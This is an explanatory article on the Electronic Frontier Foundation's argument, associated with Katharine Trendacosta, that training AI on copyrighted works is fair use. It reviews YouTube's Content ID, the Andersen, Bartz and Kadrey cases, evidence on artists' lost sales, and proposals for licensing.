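# Katharine Trendacosta and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on Fair Use and AI Training Data

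## Who Trendacosta is and what the lawsuits are about

Katharine Trendacosta is Director of Policy and Advocacy at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. EFF holds that training artificial intelligence (AI) on copyrighted works is often fair use, which under US copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission. Many writers, artists and publishers disagree and have sued AI developers.

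EFF makes a policy argument and a legal argument. The policy argument is about who would gain if training needed permission, working artists or the large companies that already buy their work on standard contracts. The legal argument is about what section 107 of the Copyright Act, the fair use provision, allows. A judge could share the policy worry and still find that the statute forbids the copying, so each argument needs its own support. Trendacosta writes mostly about the policy argument.

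### Trendacosta's work and her colleagues'

According to EFF's staff biographies, Trendacosta spent many years as a writer and editor at io9, a science fiction and science website, and that experience led her to get a law degree at the University of Southern California to learn more about fair use. In the podcast episode *Katharine Trendacosta*, she traced her interest in copyright further back, to fan fiction, the stories that readers write about other people's characters. At EFF she coordinates federal activism and is on the activism team, not the legal team.

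In December 2020 EFF published her white paper *Unfiltered*, a study of YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID. The filter compares uploaded videos with a database of files that large rights holders have submitted. When a few seconds match, YouTube automatically blocks the video, gives the rights holder the advertising money or shares the viewing statistics, depending on which penalty the rights holder chose in advance. Trendacosta objected that fair use depends on context, which software that only detects matches cannot weigh. Creators therefore edit their videos to suit the filter. Todd Nathanson, who reviews music, told her he knew what fair use meant in law, but "practically, it has absolutely no effect on what I do."

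She relied on published figures about the system and interviews with three established video makers. Creators dispute fewer than one percent of matches. She attributed this largely to fear, since a dispute can end in a formal takedown notice, and a creator who gets three of those within 90 days loses the whole channel. Fear is a plausible explanation, but some creators must also stay silent because the match was correct, and three interviews can't show how many.

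The paper's economic argument matters more for AI. Trendacosta wrote that if Congress made filters compulsory, YouTube's dominance would be assured, because no competitor could afford to build such a system and pay rights holders as YouTube does. She repeated the point in Gizmodo's *YouTube's Copyright Filter Is Crushing Video Critique*, noting that Google had already spent over $100 million on Content ID. EFF argues similarly against compulsory licences for training data, saying that a duty only rich companies can meet ends up protecting them from competitors.

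There is little on AI training itself under Trendacosta's name. The main text is "AI Art Generators and the Online Image Market", in which EFF asked what would happen to artists if training required permission. Its companion piece on the legal questions, "How We Think About Copyright and AI Art" by EFF lawyer Kit Walsh, is dated 3 April 2023, which places both in that spring. The image-market article is probably by Trendacosta and the novelist Cory Doctorow, whom EFF describes as an adviser, but this is unconfirmed, so it is safer to credit the argument to EFF.

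Trendacosta's Techdirt profile includes a July 2025 post criticising the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a new right over AI-made replicas of people. One of her objections was that the cost of complying would make it harder for new services to compete with the largest technology companies. Other posts, under the spelling Katherine Trendacosta, cover patents, website blocking and Twitter.

Most of EFF's commentary on the court cases comes from its lawyers. Tori Noble, a staff attorney, leads its work on AI and copyright and wrote its response to the first two rulings on books, *Two Courts Rule On Generative AI and Fair Use* (2025). She and Corynne McSherry, EFF's Legal Director, were counsel on an August 2026 amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to a case but wants to inform the court. They wrote *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*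 (McSherry and Noble, 2026) for EFF and a technology industry group in another suit over language models. Walsh, who directs EFF's legal projects on AI and access to knowledge, submitted its answers to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, which are the most useful guide to how EFF thinks the law applies to the technology.

### Where the copying happens

The question of whether generative AI infringes copyright is too broad to have a single answer. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) pointed out in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that the term "generative AI" covers chatbots, image generators, coding assistants and many other systems with different designs. Still, most of these systems go through the same three steps, and a developer can infringe copyright at one step but not at another.

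First the developer collects works. For image generators, this generally means scraping, or automatically downloading pictures and their accompanying text from the web. The dataset behind Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known generators, consists of five billion images that a nonprofit called LAION had indexed. Downloading a picture makes a copy of it, and copyright gives the owner control over copies. Walsh (2023), in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, accepted that storing works together as a dataset may implicate that right. Another question is where the copies came from. A developer may have bought and scanned a book, or taken it from a shadow library, a website that distributes books without permission.

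In the next step, training, a program runs over the collected works many times and adjusts the model's internal numbers until they reflect which features tend to occur together. Walsh's examples are that limes are green and that cats have four legs. Nobody owns such facts, because copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts and ideas. The legal question at this step is whether a developer may copy protected expression to extract patterns from it. Walsh thought such copying was "likely to be a fair use in most circumstances".

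Doctorow put it more bluntly in an article on AI art for Right Click Save, writing that "as a technical matter, training a model isn't a copyright infringement". Walsh, by contrast, accepts that there is copying that needs a justification, and she offers fair use as that justification. If a court found the copying unfair, it would reject her legal conclusion without contradicting her description of the technology.

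The last step is output, which is what the trained model produces in response to a request. The traditional test is whether the new work is substantially similar to the protected expression of an old one. Walsh described two ways this could happen. A model may "memorise" a work that appeared many times in its dataset and produce something recognisably like it. She considered this rare, and developers try to prevent it. Or a user may deliberately prompt the system to copy a particular work, in which case Walsh would hold the user liable.

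Walsh's account leaves unclear whom a copyright owner can sue when a model reproduces a memorised work for an innocent user, unless the developer counts as having made the copy itself. She would not blame a user who came across a near-copy by accident, and she expected courts would rarely hold developers responsible for their users' infringement.

### The four factors

Fair use is a defence to a copyright lawsuit. The copyright owner shows that someone copied protected material, and the defendant replies that the copying was fair. Nobody grants approval in advance, and the statute sets no number of words or seconds that is always safe to copy. Courts decide case by case by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market.

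Harry Brewis, known on YouTube as hbomberguy, is one of the creators in Trendacosta's 2020 paper, and his work provides a good everyday example. In July 2020, he posted a two-and-a-half-hour video criticising the animated series *RWBY*, using clips from the show to illustrate his points. No court ever ruled on the video, so one can only say how the fair use factors would probably apply.

- Purpose: Brewis used the clips to criticise the show. Lawyers call this a transformative use, one with a new purpose or character that does not merely replace the original. This factor favours him, and would probably do so even if the video earned money.
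- Nature: *RWBY* is fiction, and courts protect creative works more strongly than factual ones. That counts against Brewis somewhat, though it helps him that the studio had already released the series.
- Amount: Brewis took short clips. The test is whether he took more than his purpose needed, and for some purposes, such as a musical parody, a person may need the whole work.
- Market effect: a harsh review may well put people off the show, but that is not the kind of harm the law counts. What matters is market substitution, where the new use supplies the original's protected expression and so costs the owner sales or licences. Hardly anyone would watch a long complaint about *RWBY* in place of *RWBY*.

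Although Brewis has a strong fair use case, he spent an extra week and a half re-editing until no clip ran over five seconds, and paid a lawyer $1,000 to check that he was within his rights. Fair use depends on context, so it is hard to rely on before a judge has ruled. EFF sees the same pressure on AI companies, which may settle or buy licences because fighting in court is risky, even where EFF believes they would win.

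Fair use is harder to judge for AI training than for a video review. Brewis used fragments of a show, while a developer typically copies millions of whole works. His video also comments on the show it borrows from, but a model's output usually doesn't comment on any particular work and may be sold to the same customers who once hired the artists. EFF has answers to these points, but the comparison with a critic isn't one of them.

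### The lawsuits

Nobody seems to keep a settled count of the US suits. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, put the number at over forty in an undated analysis that described most of them as filed within the previous two years. That is an old figure, best read as a minimum. Five of the cases test EFF's position from different sides:

- *Andersen v. Stability AI*: as the Center for Art Law recounts, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023 over the use of their images in developing image generators.
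- *Bartz v. Anthropic*: a group of authors sued the developer of the Claude models for copying their books, including copies from shadow libraries.
- *Kadrey v. Meta*: authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta, alleging that it downloaded pirated copies of their books to train its Llama model.
- *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*: a legal publisher sued a start-up that had used its headnotes, short editorial summaries of points in court decisions, to develop a rival search tool.
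- *New York Times v. OpenAI*: the newspaper sued over the use of its journalism to train the models behind ChatGPT. To Goldberg, a researcher quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, a central part of the suit is whether AI output substitutes for the human work that went into it.

Other questions besides fair use matter in this litigation, although the Hudson Institute called it the only one that really does. In its own amicus brief in *Kadrey*, EFF complained that the authors were trying to side-step fair use by attacking how Meta obtained the books, not what Meta did with them. The *Times* case also covers what happens after training, when a model may reproduce text. *Ross* is relevant because the start-up trained a product on a competitor's material, though the case doesn't involve a chatbot or an image generator.

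In an overview written before the 2025 rulings on books, EFF said the lawsuits could end with the rights holders winning, the developers winning, or everyone settling. It thought the developers had the better argument, and suspected that much of the litigation was meant to gain leverage in settlement talks. OpenAI and Google had already signed licensing deals with Reddit, the *Wall Street Journal* and others, and EFF put the market for training data at $2.5 billion. EFF thought the companies almost certainly owed nothing and had signed the deals as insurance against lawsuits. A publisher can cite the same deals as proof that there is a market for its work, and that a developer who trains on it without paying deprives it of a sale.

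## What happens if training requires permission: the 2023 article and Andersen v. Stability AI

In its 2023 article on the online image market, EFF set aside the legal questions and asked readers to imagine that nobody could train a model on copyrighted work without permission. EFF predicted that this rule, which many artists want, would help them at first but later leave them worse off.

### From permission to replacement

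A developer who needed a licence for every picture in a training set would have to find and pay an enormous number of people. EFF expected AI tools to disappear or get worse at first, which would take some pressure off artists' pay. It called this a pyrrhic victory because it expected the largest companies to then take over AI development. Those companies can assemble a collection by making workers hand over a "training right" as a condition of the job.

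A small number of companies commission millions of works every year under standard contracts that artists can't negotiate. If training required permission, these companies could add a clause giving them the training rights too, and an illustrator who refused it would lose the job. EFF wrote that game companies were already doing this to voice actors, who had to begin each recording session by waiving any right to control whether their voices were used to train a model.

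Once a company holds the rights, it can train a model to do the work of the people who signed those rights over. EFF's main example was Getty Images, the dominant agency for stock and event photographs. Getty's largest expense is the fees it pays to creative workers, so it has a strong reason to build a model that lets it avoid those fees. EFF expected the same from the two publishers that control nearly all comic book creation. Meanwhile, a child who wanted to make a comic from text prompts would have no tool for it.

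Getty introduced an image generator trained on its own library shortly after asking a court to order the destruction of Stable Diffusion, as Tori Noble noted in a February 2025 post for EFF. In *Lost in Compression*, Malevé (2024) described the two companies as differing in method, with Stability AI appropriating pictures directly and Getty doing so by contract, using its dominant market position.

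But Getty did this without any court having ruled that training needs permission, which exposes a gap in EFF's argument. If training is fair use, a comic publisher can still replace its illustrators with a model without their signatures. Much American comics work is also "work made for hire", so the publisher owns the copyright from the start and would need no new contract clause. EFF gave good reasons to think a permission rule wouldn't save these jobs, but it didn't show that the rule would eliminate more jobs than fair use would. A permission rule would also let an artist who sells her own work and keeps her copyrights refuse to have that work used for training.

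The rule would have a bigger effect on who else can build a model, and EFF has better evidence for this effect. McSherry and Noble pointed out in their 2026 brief that at least 64 percent of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes), and a licensed version would require deals with the owners of all kinds of pages, many of them scraped over a decade ago. It would have to leave out every "orphan work", a work whose owner nobody can find. Copyright owners could also refuse to license their work to competitors, as Thomson Reuters did when Ross asked to license its material.

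### The Getty watermark

In its lawsuit against Stability AI, Getty offered an AI-generated picture with a distorted Getty watermark as proof that its photographs were turning up in the generator's output. EFF argued instead that the generator treats the watermark as part of what a red carpet looks like, because so many red-carpet photographs carry it. EFF compared this to a program that learns to recognise tumours from photographs. The program may learn to look for a ruler, because radiologists photograph cancerous tumours next to one to show their size.

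This explains well how a watermark can appear on a picture that copies no particular photograph. It doesn't help Stability AI on what went into training, since a model could hardly learn the watermark without being trained on a great many Getty pictures. It also doesn't defeat a trademark claim, which is about whether the public will be misled. Weld (2026), in *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed*, reported that a California judge dismissed only one of Getty's seven counts in April 2026. The *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) schedules the jury trial to start on 18 January 2028.

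### The Writers Guild and other alternatives

EFF called artists' fear of losing work valid and noted that software had already replaced some human transcribers. It preferred to address the problem through labour agreements, and its model was a proposal from the Writers Guild of America West. The union, which represents film and television writers, was renegotiating its basic contract with the studios at the time.

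Under the proposal, AI-generated text could serve as research material, but it could not replace a writer or count as source material for an adaptation. The Guild also believed that nobody could hold copyright in AI-generated text, so a studio would have to choose between paying a writer and owning no rights in the script. EFF thought this approach was very smart but disagreed with the Guild's description of AI output as a mosaic of the training data.

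The Guild won most of this in September 2023, after a 148-day strike. Under the agreement, AI cannot write or rewrite a script, and AI-generated text doesn't count as source material. Studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and can't require them to use AI. The agreement left training open, and the Guild reserved the right to argue that using its members' scripts for training breaks the agreement or the law. Video game voice actors also went on strike, and in 2025 they won rules on consent and disclosure for digital replicas of their voices. So the contract terms that EFF described in 2023 could change, at least where workers had a union to fight them.

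Most illustrators have no such union. They tend to be freelancers, and US antitrust law generally stops independent contractors from bargaining together over prices. This makes EFF's favourite example hard to copy in illustration, the trade its article was about.

In its February 2025 post, EFF made broader proposals, calling for stronger antitrust enforcement, worker protections and comprehensive privacy laws. It also repeated Doctorow's comparison of giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. Antitrust enforcement does address the bargaining power at the centre of the 2023 argument, but the post lists policy areas without a worked-out plan for an illustrator who is losing commissions now. EFF has also opposed a milder measure than licensing. In *California's A.B. 412*, Mullin (2025) criticised a state bill that would have made developers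 track and disclose every registered work they trained on, because he thought the burden could crush start-ups.

### What the artists claimed in Andersen

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists themselves, rather than an agency like Getty, are asking for control over training. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed nearly all of the three original plaintiffs' claims, leaving only the claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by using scraped pictures for training. In *Significant roadblocks for plaintiffs in generative artificial intelligence lawsuit*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb pointed out a difficulty for the artists, who had themselves alleged that no output was likely to closely match a particular training image.

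The plaintiffs tried again with an amended complaint that added seven artists and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped to train Stable Diffusion. The complaint makes three claims of direct infringement. The first is that the developers copied the pictures to train on them. The second is that the finished model is itself an infringing copy, because the pictures remain inside it in some form. The third, which depends on the second, is that anyone who distributes the model is also distributing the pictures.

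In EFF's companion post, Walsh had disputed the idea that the model stores its training images. She put Stable Diffusion at four gigabytes and its training images at more than five billion, which comes to 0.8 bytes per image. A byte holds about one letter of text, and even the smallest image file takes up thousands of bytes. Her division is correct, but five billion is the size of the whole LAION index. The developers trained the early versions mainly on parts of it, first about 2.3 billion images with English captions and later about 600 million that a program had rated as attractive. Even with 600 million images, there are fewer than seven bytes per image, so Stable Diffusion can't be storing them all.

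The model could still be storing some of its training images, since an average doesn't rule out exceptions. Walsh accepted this, but put the chance of a training image being duplicated in the output at less than one in a million, even with a prompt designed to do it. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues had tested the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data and found near-copies of 109, or about one in 3,200. Walsh's figure probably comes from the same experiment. Carlini's team generated 500 pictures for each image, 175 million in all, and 109 out of 175 million is less than one in a million. Walsh's figure would then be the chance that a single attempt produces a copy. One in 3,200 is more relevant to an artist whose picture is all over the web, but most pictures appear less often, so their risk should be much lower.

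### The August 2024 order and where the case stands

Orrick ruled on the amended complaint in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, on 12 August 2024. The defendants had asked him to dismiss the claims before any evidence was presented, so he had to assume the artists' factual allegations were true and decide whether they made a plausible case.

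| Claim | Defendants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | All four | Goes ahead |
| Inducing others to infringe | Stability AI, Runway | Goes ahead |
| False endorsement and imitation of the artists' distinctive look, under trademark law | Midjourney | Goes ahead |
| Removing or falsifying copyright information | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | Over |
| Unjust enrichment | All four | Dismissed, with one last chance to amend |
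| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | Over |

The trademark claims arose because Midjourney's chief executive had promoted a list of 4,700 artists, including some of the plaintiffs, whose styles the product could imitate.

Orrick wrote that it didn't matter at this stage whether the model contained the works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", much as a film is still a film on videotape. The artists also relied on a statement by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that can "recreate" any of them. Taken literally, this can't be true because, as Walsh explained, every picture would have to be recoverable after being compressed to a fifty-thousandth of its size. But a judge must accept plausible allegations at this stage, and wouldn't reject one that came from the defendant's own chief executive.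 DeviantArt cited Carlini's low count in reply, and Orrick left the argument over that study for later. He also refused to declare DeviantArt's use fair without evidence.

EFF called the ruling "a dangerous precedent". It objected that Orrick had relied on pictures made by typing in the artists' names, because the pictures were similar in style and nobody owns a style. EFF is right about style, but it overstated the ruling's importance. Orrick wrote that the pictures helped make the claims plausible but didn't establish infringement. EFF also stated that training alone can't give rise to a claim, yet the training claim was the only one to survive in 2023, and Runway didn't ask Orrick to dismiss it.

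The High Court in London has since taken a position closer to Walsh's. In November 2025 it rejected Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion is an infringing copy, because the model doesn't store the photographs. The court was applying UK law, so Orrick doesn't have to follow its ruling.

Judge Orrick's own decision is a long way off. NYU JIPEL, a law journal, gave the original trial date as 8 September 2026. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he extended the schedule twice in 2026, and that the summary judgment hearing is now set for 29 September 2027, with no trial date. The hearing will also cover whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of other artists. The artists asked for the latest delay and Stability AI opposed it. Orrick said he doesn't expect to grant another.

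Another case could produce a ruling on image generators first. EVOX Productions is suing over about 104,000 car photographs, and in October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss its claims, partly on the ground that training is fair use (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). The court may tell them, as Orrick told DeviantArt, that the fair use argument has to wait for evidence.

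### What happened when a marketplace let AI images in

While the court cases continue, some evidence already exists on how image generators affect artists' sales. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes a study by Samuel Goldberg of Stanford and H. Tai Lam of the University of California, Los Angeles. They used data from a large online marketplace for stock images, covering over 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers. In December 2022 the marketplace began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them. It kept them out of markets mainly for editorial use, so the researchers could compare markets with and without AI images.

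The markets open to AI received 78 percent more images each month than the closed ones and had 88 percent more active sellers. The number of artists working without AI fell by an additional 23 percent. Total sales rose by 39 percent, but sales of images made without AI fell. Goldberg concluded that buyers treat AI and non-AI images as substitutes. He also found that the average quality of the non-AI images improved, probably because the weaker artists had left.

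These results support what EFF conceded about lost work, but they give less support to its claim that for every AI image that displaces a small commission, countless others displace nobody. The rise in total sales suggests that many of the new images met demand that nobody was serving before, but human artists still sold less. The results may not apply to commissioned work, such as a book cover, where the buyer wants something that isn't in any catalogue.

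Goldberg and Lam compared markets with and without AI images, not models trained with and without permission, so their results don't show whether a permission rule would have helped. If a company had trained an equally good generator on licensed pictures, the artists on this marketplace would presumably have lost the same sales. The researchers didn't think their findings justified a ban. The dispute over market dilution, which came to a head in the book cases, is about whether copyright law should count such losses at all.

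### Consent and payment

Many artists object not only to lost sales but also to having supplied the material for their own replacement without being asked. The philosopher Trystan Goetze tried to develop this second objection into a rigorous argument in *AI Art is Theft* (2024). Goetze argued that developers steal creative labour, relying on John Locke's theory that people come to own things by putting their labour into them. Goetze distinguished this from an art heist, since the artists still have their pictures. Plagiarism, the false claim to have made someone else's work, is not the central charge either.

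EFF defended Stable Diffusion by comparing it to human artists, who learn from each other's work all the time. Goetze answered that image generators break the customs that make such borrowing acceptable. In Goetze's view, they distribute the benefits unjustly, ignore consent on a huge scale, and repeat a colonial pattern of extraction and exploitation.

Goetze's argument is ethical, and a court could accept all of it and still find fair use. It does show a gap in EFF's comparison with an art student, who doesn't take in billions of pictures for a company. But it isn't clear that a permission rule would satisfy Goetze. An illustrator who signs away her training rights because she needs the job has consented only on paper, and if the practice is wrong because it is exploitative, much of the wrong remains. On this point, Goetze's argument is quite compatible with EFF's.

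Collective licensing might get around both the standard contract and the impossible number of negotiations. Music has worked this way for a century. A bar pays a society such as ASCAP for the right to play songs, and the society divides the money among its members. Developers could pay a similar society for training, and small ones could pay less. Since the society would pay artists directly, a publisher couldn't keep the money, as long as the rules also stopped it from taking their right to payment by contract. STIM, the Swedish music society, began offering a licence for AI training in 2025.

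Collective licensing would be harder for pictures than for songs, because songs have registered writers, while a picture on the web often has no name attached. The payments might also be tiny. If the whole $2.5 billion that EFF counted as the market for training data went to the owners of the images in LAION's index, each image would earn fifty cents. An illustrator with 200 pictures online would get $100, which wouldn't make up for a lost commission. Collective licensing could establish that artists are owed something, but it probably wouldn't provide any of them with much income.

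### Do the recent deals bear EFF out?

The best-known deals of 2025 were between companies with money and companies with large collections, as EFF had predicted. The *New York Times* licensed its journalism to Amazon, partly for training, and the record companies Universal and Warner settled lawsuits against AI music services by agreeing to license them. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the judge in the OpenAI cases that "robust" licensing markets for training exist. Two months earlier, McSherry and Noble had argued, quoting the law professor Matthew Sag, that licensing "does not scale". Both can be right, since large companies may make many deals with each other and never make one with the owner of a small website.

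These deals went ahead while the law was unsettled, so they don't show what a permission rule would add. Commenting on Noble's post in *AI and Copyright* (Currier, 2025), the library scientist Kip Currier took the opposite view to EFF's. He argued that letting large technology companies skip the licences gives them an unfair advantage. He has a point, because the rich companies save the most on licences if training is free. They can also afford the computing power, whose cost keeps most newcomers out of the market for the largest models whatever a court decides about data.

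The prediction about contracts is harder to check because few of these contracts are public. EFF's best evidence comes from earlier deals between music companies and streaming services. EFF wrote that Google reportedly paid more than $400 million to a single label and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 percent of the company, but that labels often failed to share such payments with their artists. In November 2024, by contrast, HarperCollins confirmed that it was licensing some of its older nonfiction to a technology company for training, and it asked the authors first, offering them $2,500 a title. Those authors had signed their contracts before anyone thought of training rights. A new author whose contract already includes the clause is in a weaker position to refuse.

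## The legal case for fair use and the rulings on books: Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

EFF's argument about who gains from licensing only matters if the law allows training without a licence. Its lawyers think the law does, because developers copy books to analyse them and US courts allowed copying for analysis long before chatbots existed.

### Training as analysis

EFF compares AI training to search indexing in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026). A search engine has to copy web pages to index them, and nobody reads its copies in place of the pages. An AI developer likewise copies texts to extract statistical relationships from them. EFF therefore considers training transformative under the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use.

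EFF's lawyers have several precedents for this. In 2003 and 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, allowed image search engines to copy pictures and show them as thumbnails. In 2009 the Fourth Circuit allowed a plagiarism checker to store students' essays. The most important precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, which the Second Circuit in New York decided in 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without asking their authors, and it let users search the full text and see "snippets" of a few lines around the search term. The court ruled that this was fair use.

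*Authors Guild* also helps EFF on the amount taken. Google copied whole books, and the court accepted this because nobody can search a whole book with a partial copy. The judges cared more about how much text reached the public, and even a determined user could piece together no more than 16 percent of a book. The second factor, the nature of the work, is harder for EFF when the books are novels. EFF's 2026 briefs barely mention this factor, and courts seldom give it much weight.

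On market harm, the court gave the example of a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. If a snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, the student no longer needs the book. The biographer may lose a sale, but only because the snippet revealed a fact, which copyright doesn't protect. EFF applies the same reasoning to AI and would count only market substitution as harm. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a rap version of a song's lyrics could harm a market that belongs to the songwriter, but a new song inspired by the same love story could not, even if it drew listeners away.

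A language model differs from a search engine, though, because it can write something for people to read instead of the book. Google's project couldn't do that, and the Second Circuit still thought it tested the boundaries of fair use. *Google v. Oracle* (2021) may be a better precedent for EFF. The Supreme Court let Google copy about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code to build Android, a new product rather than an index. But the code was mostly functional, so the second factor favoured Google much more than it would favour a company that copies novels.

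### Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled on fair use in *Bartz* on 23 June 2025. The *Order on Fair Use* describes how Anthropic got its books. In June 2021, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, knowing they were pirated. The company took at least two million more from another shadow library in July 2022. Later it bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

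Alsup weighed the factors separately for each group of copies, as the law firm Finnegan set out in its summary:

| Copies | Purpose | Nature | Amount | Market effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for training | For fair use | Against | For | For | Fair use |
| Scanned from print books Anthropic had bought | For | Against | For | Neutral | Fair use |
| Pirated and kept in a permanent library | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair use |

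Alsup compared the model in training to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The three authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave its users infringing copies of their books, and he wrote that they would have had a different case if Claude had done so. They did complain that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing books.

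Alsup allowed the scans because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with searchable ones that took up less space. In *Mixed decision in Anthropic AI case*, the Authors Guild objected that courts had already refused to treat a change of format as transformative in cases against the music reseller ReDigi and the Internet Archive. But those defendants made their digital copies available to the public, which Anthropic did not do with its scans. The Guild had a stronger complaint that Alsup had ruled before the authors could finish gathering evidence of harm.

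The pirated library was a separate matter because Anthropic wanted more than training data. It set out to keep "all the books in the world" and kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them. Anthropic relied on older cases in which companies had copied video games to make compatible products. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Alsup replied that those companies had bought the games first.

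He also doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating books that were otherwise available, even if it used them only for training and then deleted them. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes him calling such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing". But he added that he didn't need to decide the case on that rule, so the remark is dicta, a comment that isn't part of the decision and isn't binding.

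### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated library, and in July 2025 he let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners. The law allows damages of at least $750 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class covered about 480,000 works, far fewer than the seven million files, because many files were duplicates or contained books that nobody had registered in time. Anthropic could therefore have owed between $360 million and more than $70 billion.

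Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees. Authors usually share this payment with their publishers. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) dates the settlement's final approval to July 2026.

A settlement sets no precedent because it is a contract. The judge who approves it checks that the terms are fair to the class, but doesn't decide who would have won. The Bartz settlement also ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could review Alsup's reasoning. His ruling on training still stands, but it doesn't bind other judges, even in his own court.

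Anthropic paid the $3,000 for downloading and keeping pirated books, not for training on them. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one second-hand copy of each book and scans it owes the authors nothing for training on it.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court sided with Meta in a lawsuit brought by thirteen authors. He agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative, but he thought that developers who train on copyrighted books without paying would usually lose.

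His reason was market dilution, the theory that large numbers of non-infringing AI works harm the market for the works used in training. Earlier fair use cases had involved a single new work, such as a parody, or a tool such as a search engine. In a passage that Legal Newsline quoted, Chhabria wrote that a language model can generate "literally millions of secondary works" with very little time or creativity. For the same reason, he thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren did not fit.

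Chhabria thought famous writers would probably keep their readers despite the flood, but that it could prevent "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*.

Meta won because the authors had hardly raised dilution. They left it out of their complaint and their motion for summary judgment, and they offered no meaningful evidence of it, while Meta had evidence that its model hadn't reduced their sales. The authors relied mainly on two other harms. One was that Llama could reproduce their books, but nobody had got it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. The other was lost licence fees for training. Both judges refused to count those fees, as Wakefield, Hayes and colleagues noted in *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. If the lack of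 a fee counted as harm, a copyright owner could defeat any fair use defence by offering to sell a licence.

Chhabria wrote that his ruling didn't mean Meta's training was lawful, only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". He also rejected the idea that making developers pay would harm the public interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. That is close to a rejection of EFF's policy argument, although the defendant was one of the world's richest companies, not a start-up. The plaintiffs have since asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

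### "One gets it right"

Tori Noble wrote for EFF the next day that Alsup had been right and that Chhabria had reached the right outcome but bungled the analysis. She added that much of Chhabria's opinion was dicta that later courts could discount, and she found three mistakes in it.

Her first objection was that Chhabria had treated market harm as the most important factor, although the Supreme Court has held since *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that no single factor controls. She is right about *Campbell*, but the Court itself had called market harm the most important element of fair use in 1985.

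The second was that he had imagined a developer who trains a model on one kind of book to produce more of that kind. This seems to miss his point, because a general-purpose model can also write romance novels, and it doesn't matter to a romance novelist that the model also writes code.

Noble's third objection, the one that could decide later cases, was that copyright doesn't protect anyone from competition by works that don't infringe. She called such competition "a feature, not a bug".

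She didn't mention the pirated library in that post. In January 2026 EFF wrote that it disagreed with "other parts" of Alsup's decision but didn't say which. EFF most likely meant his treatment of pirated books, since its lawyers later argued against a ban on training with them.

### The case against EFF

The Copyright Office had set out much of the opposing case in a draft report on AI training on 9 May 2025. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. The law professor Edward Lee, quoted in *Full report here* (2025), thought the Office favoured copyright owners on balance, although it agreed that training is often transformative. According to *U.S. Copyright Office releases AI fair use report amid leadership upheaval*, the Office rejected the comparison between training and human learning. It also held that knowingly using pirated copies should count against a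 developer.

The Office also accepted market dilution, though it admitted this was uncharted territory. Its argument starts from the wording of the fourth factor, "the effect of the use upon the potential market" for the work. The statute doesn't say the effect has to come from an infringing copy.

EFF replied that month that no court had endorsed the theory, though this was no longer quite true six weeks later. It also called the theory speculative, because fans of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels won't necessarily buy just any AI-generated romance novel. That is a fair point about a bestselling author, and Chhabria made a similar one. It is weaker for less famous artists, since Goldberg and Lam found that buyers of stock images treated AI pictures as substitutes. Nobody has shown the same for novels in these cases.

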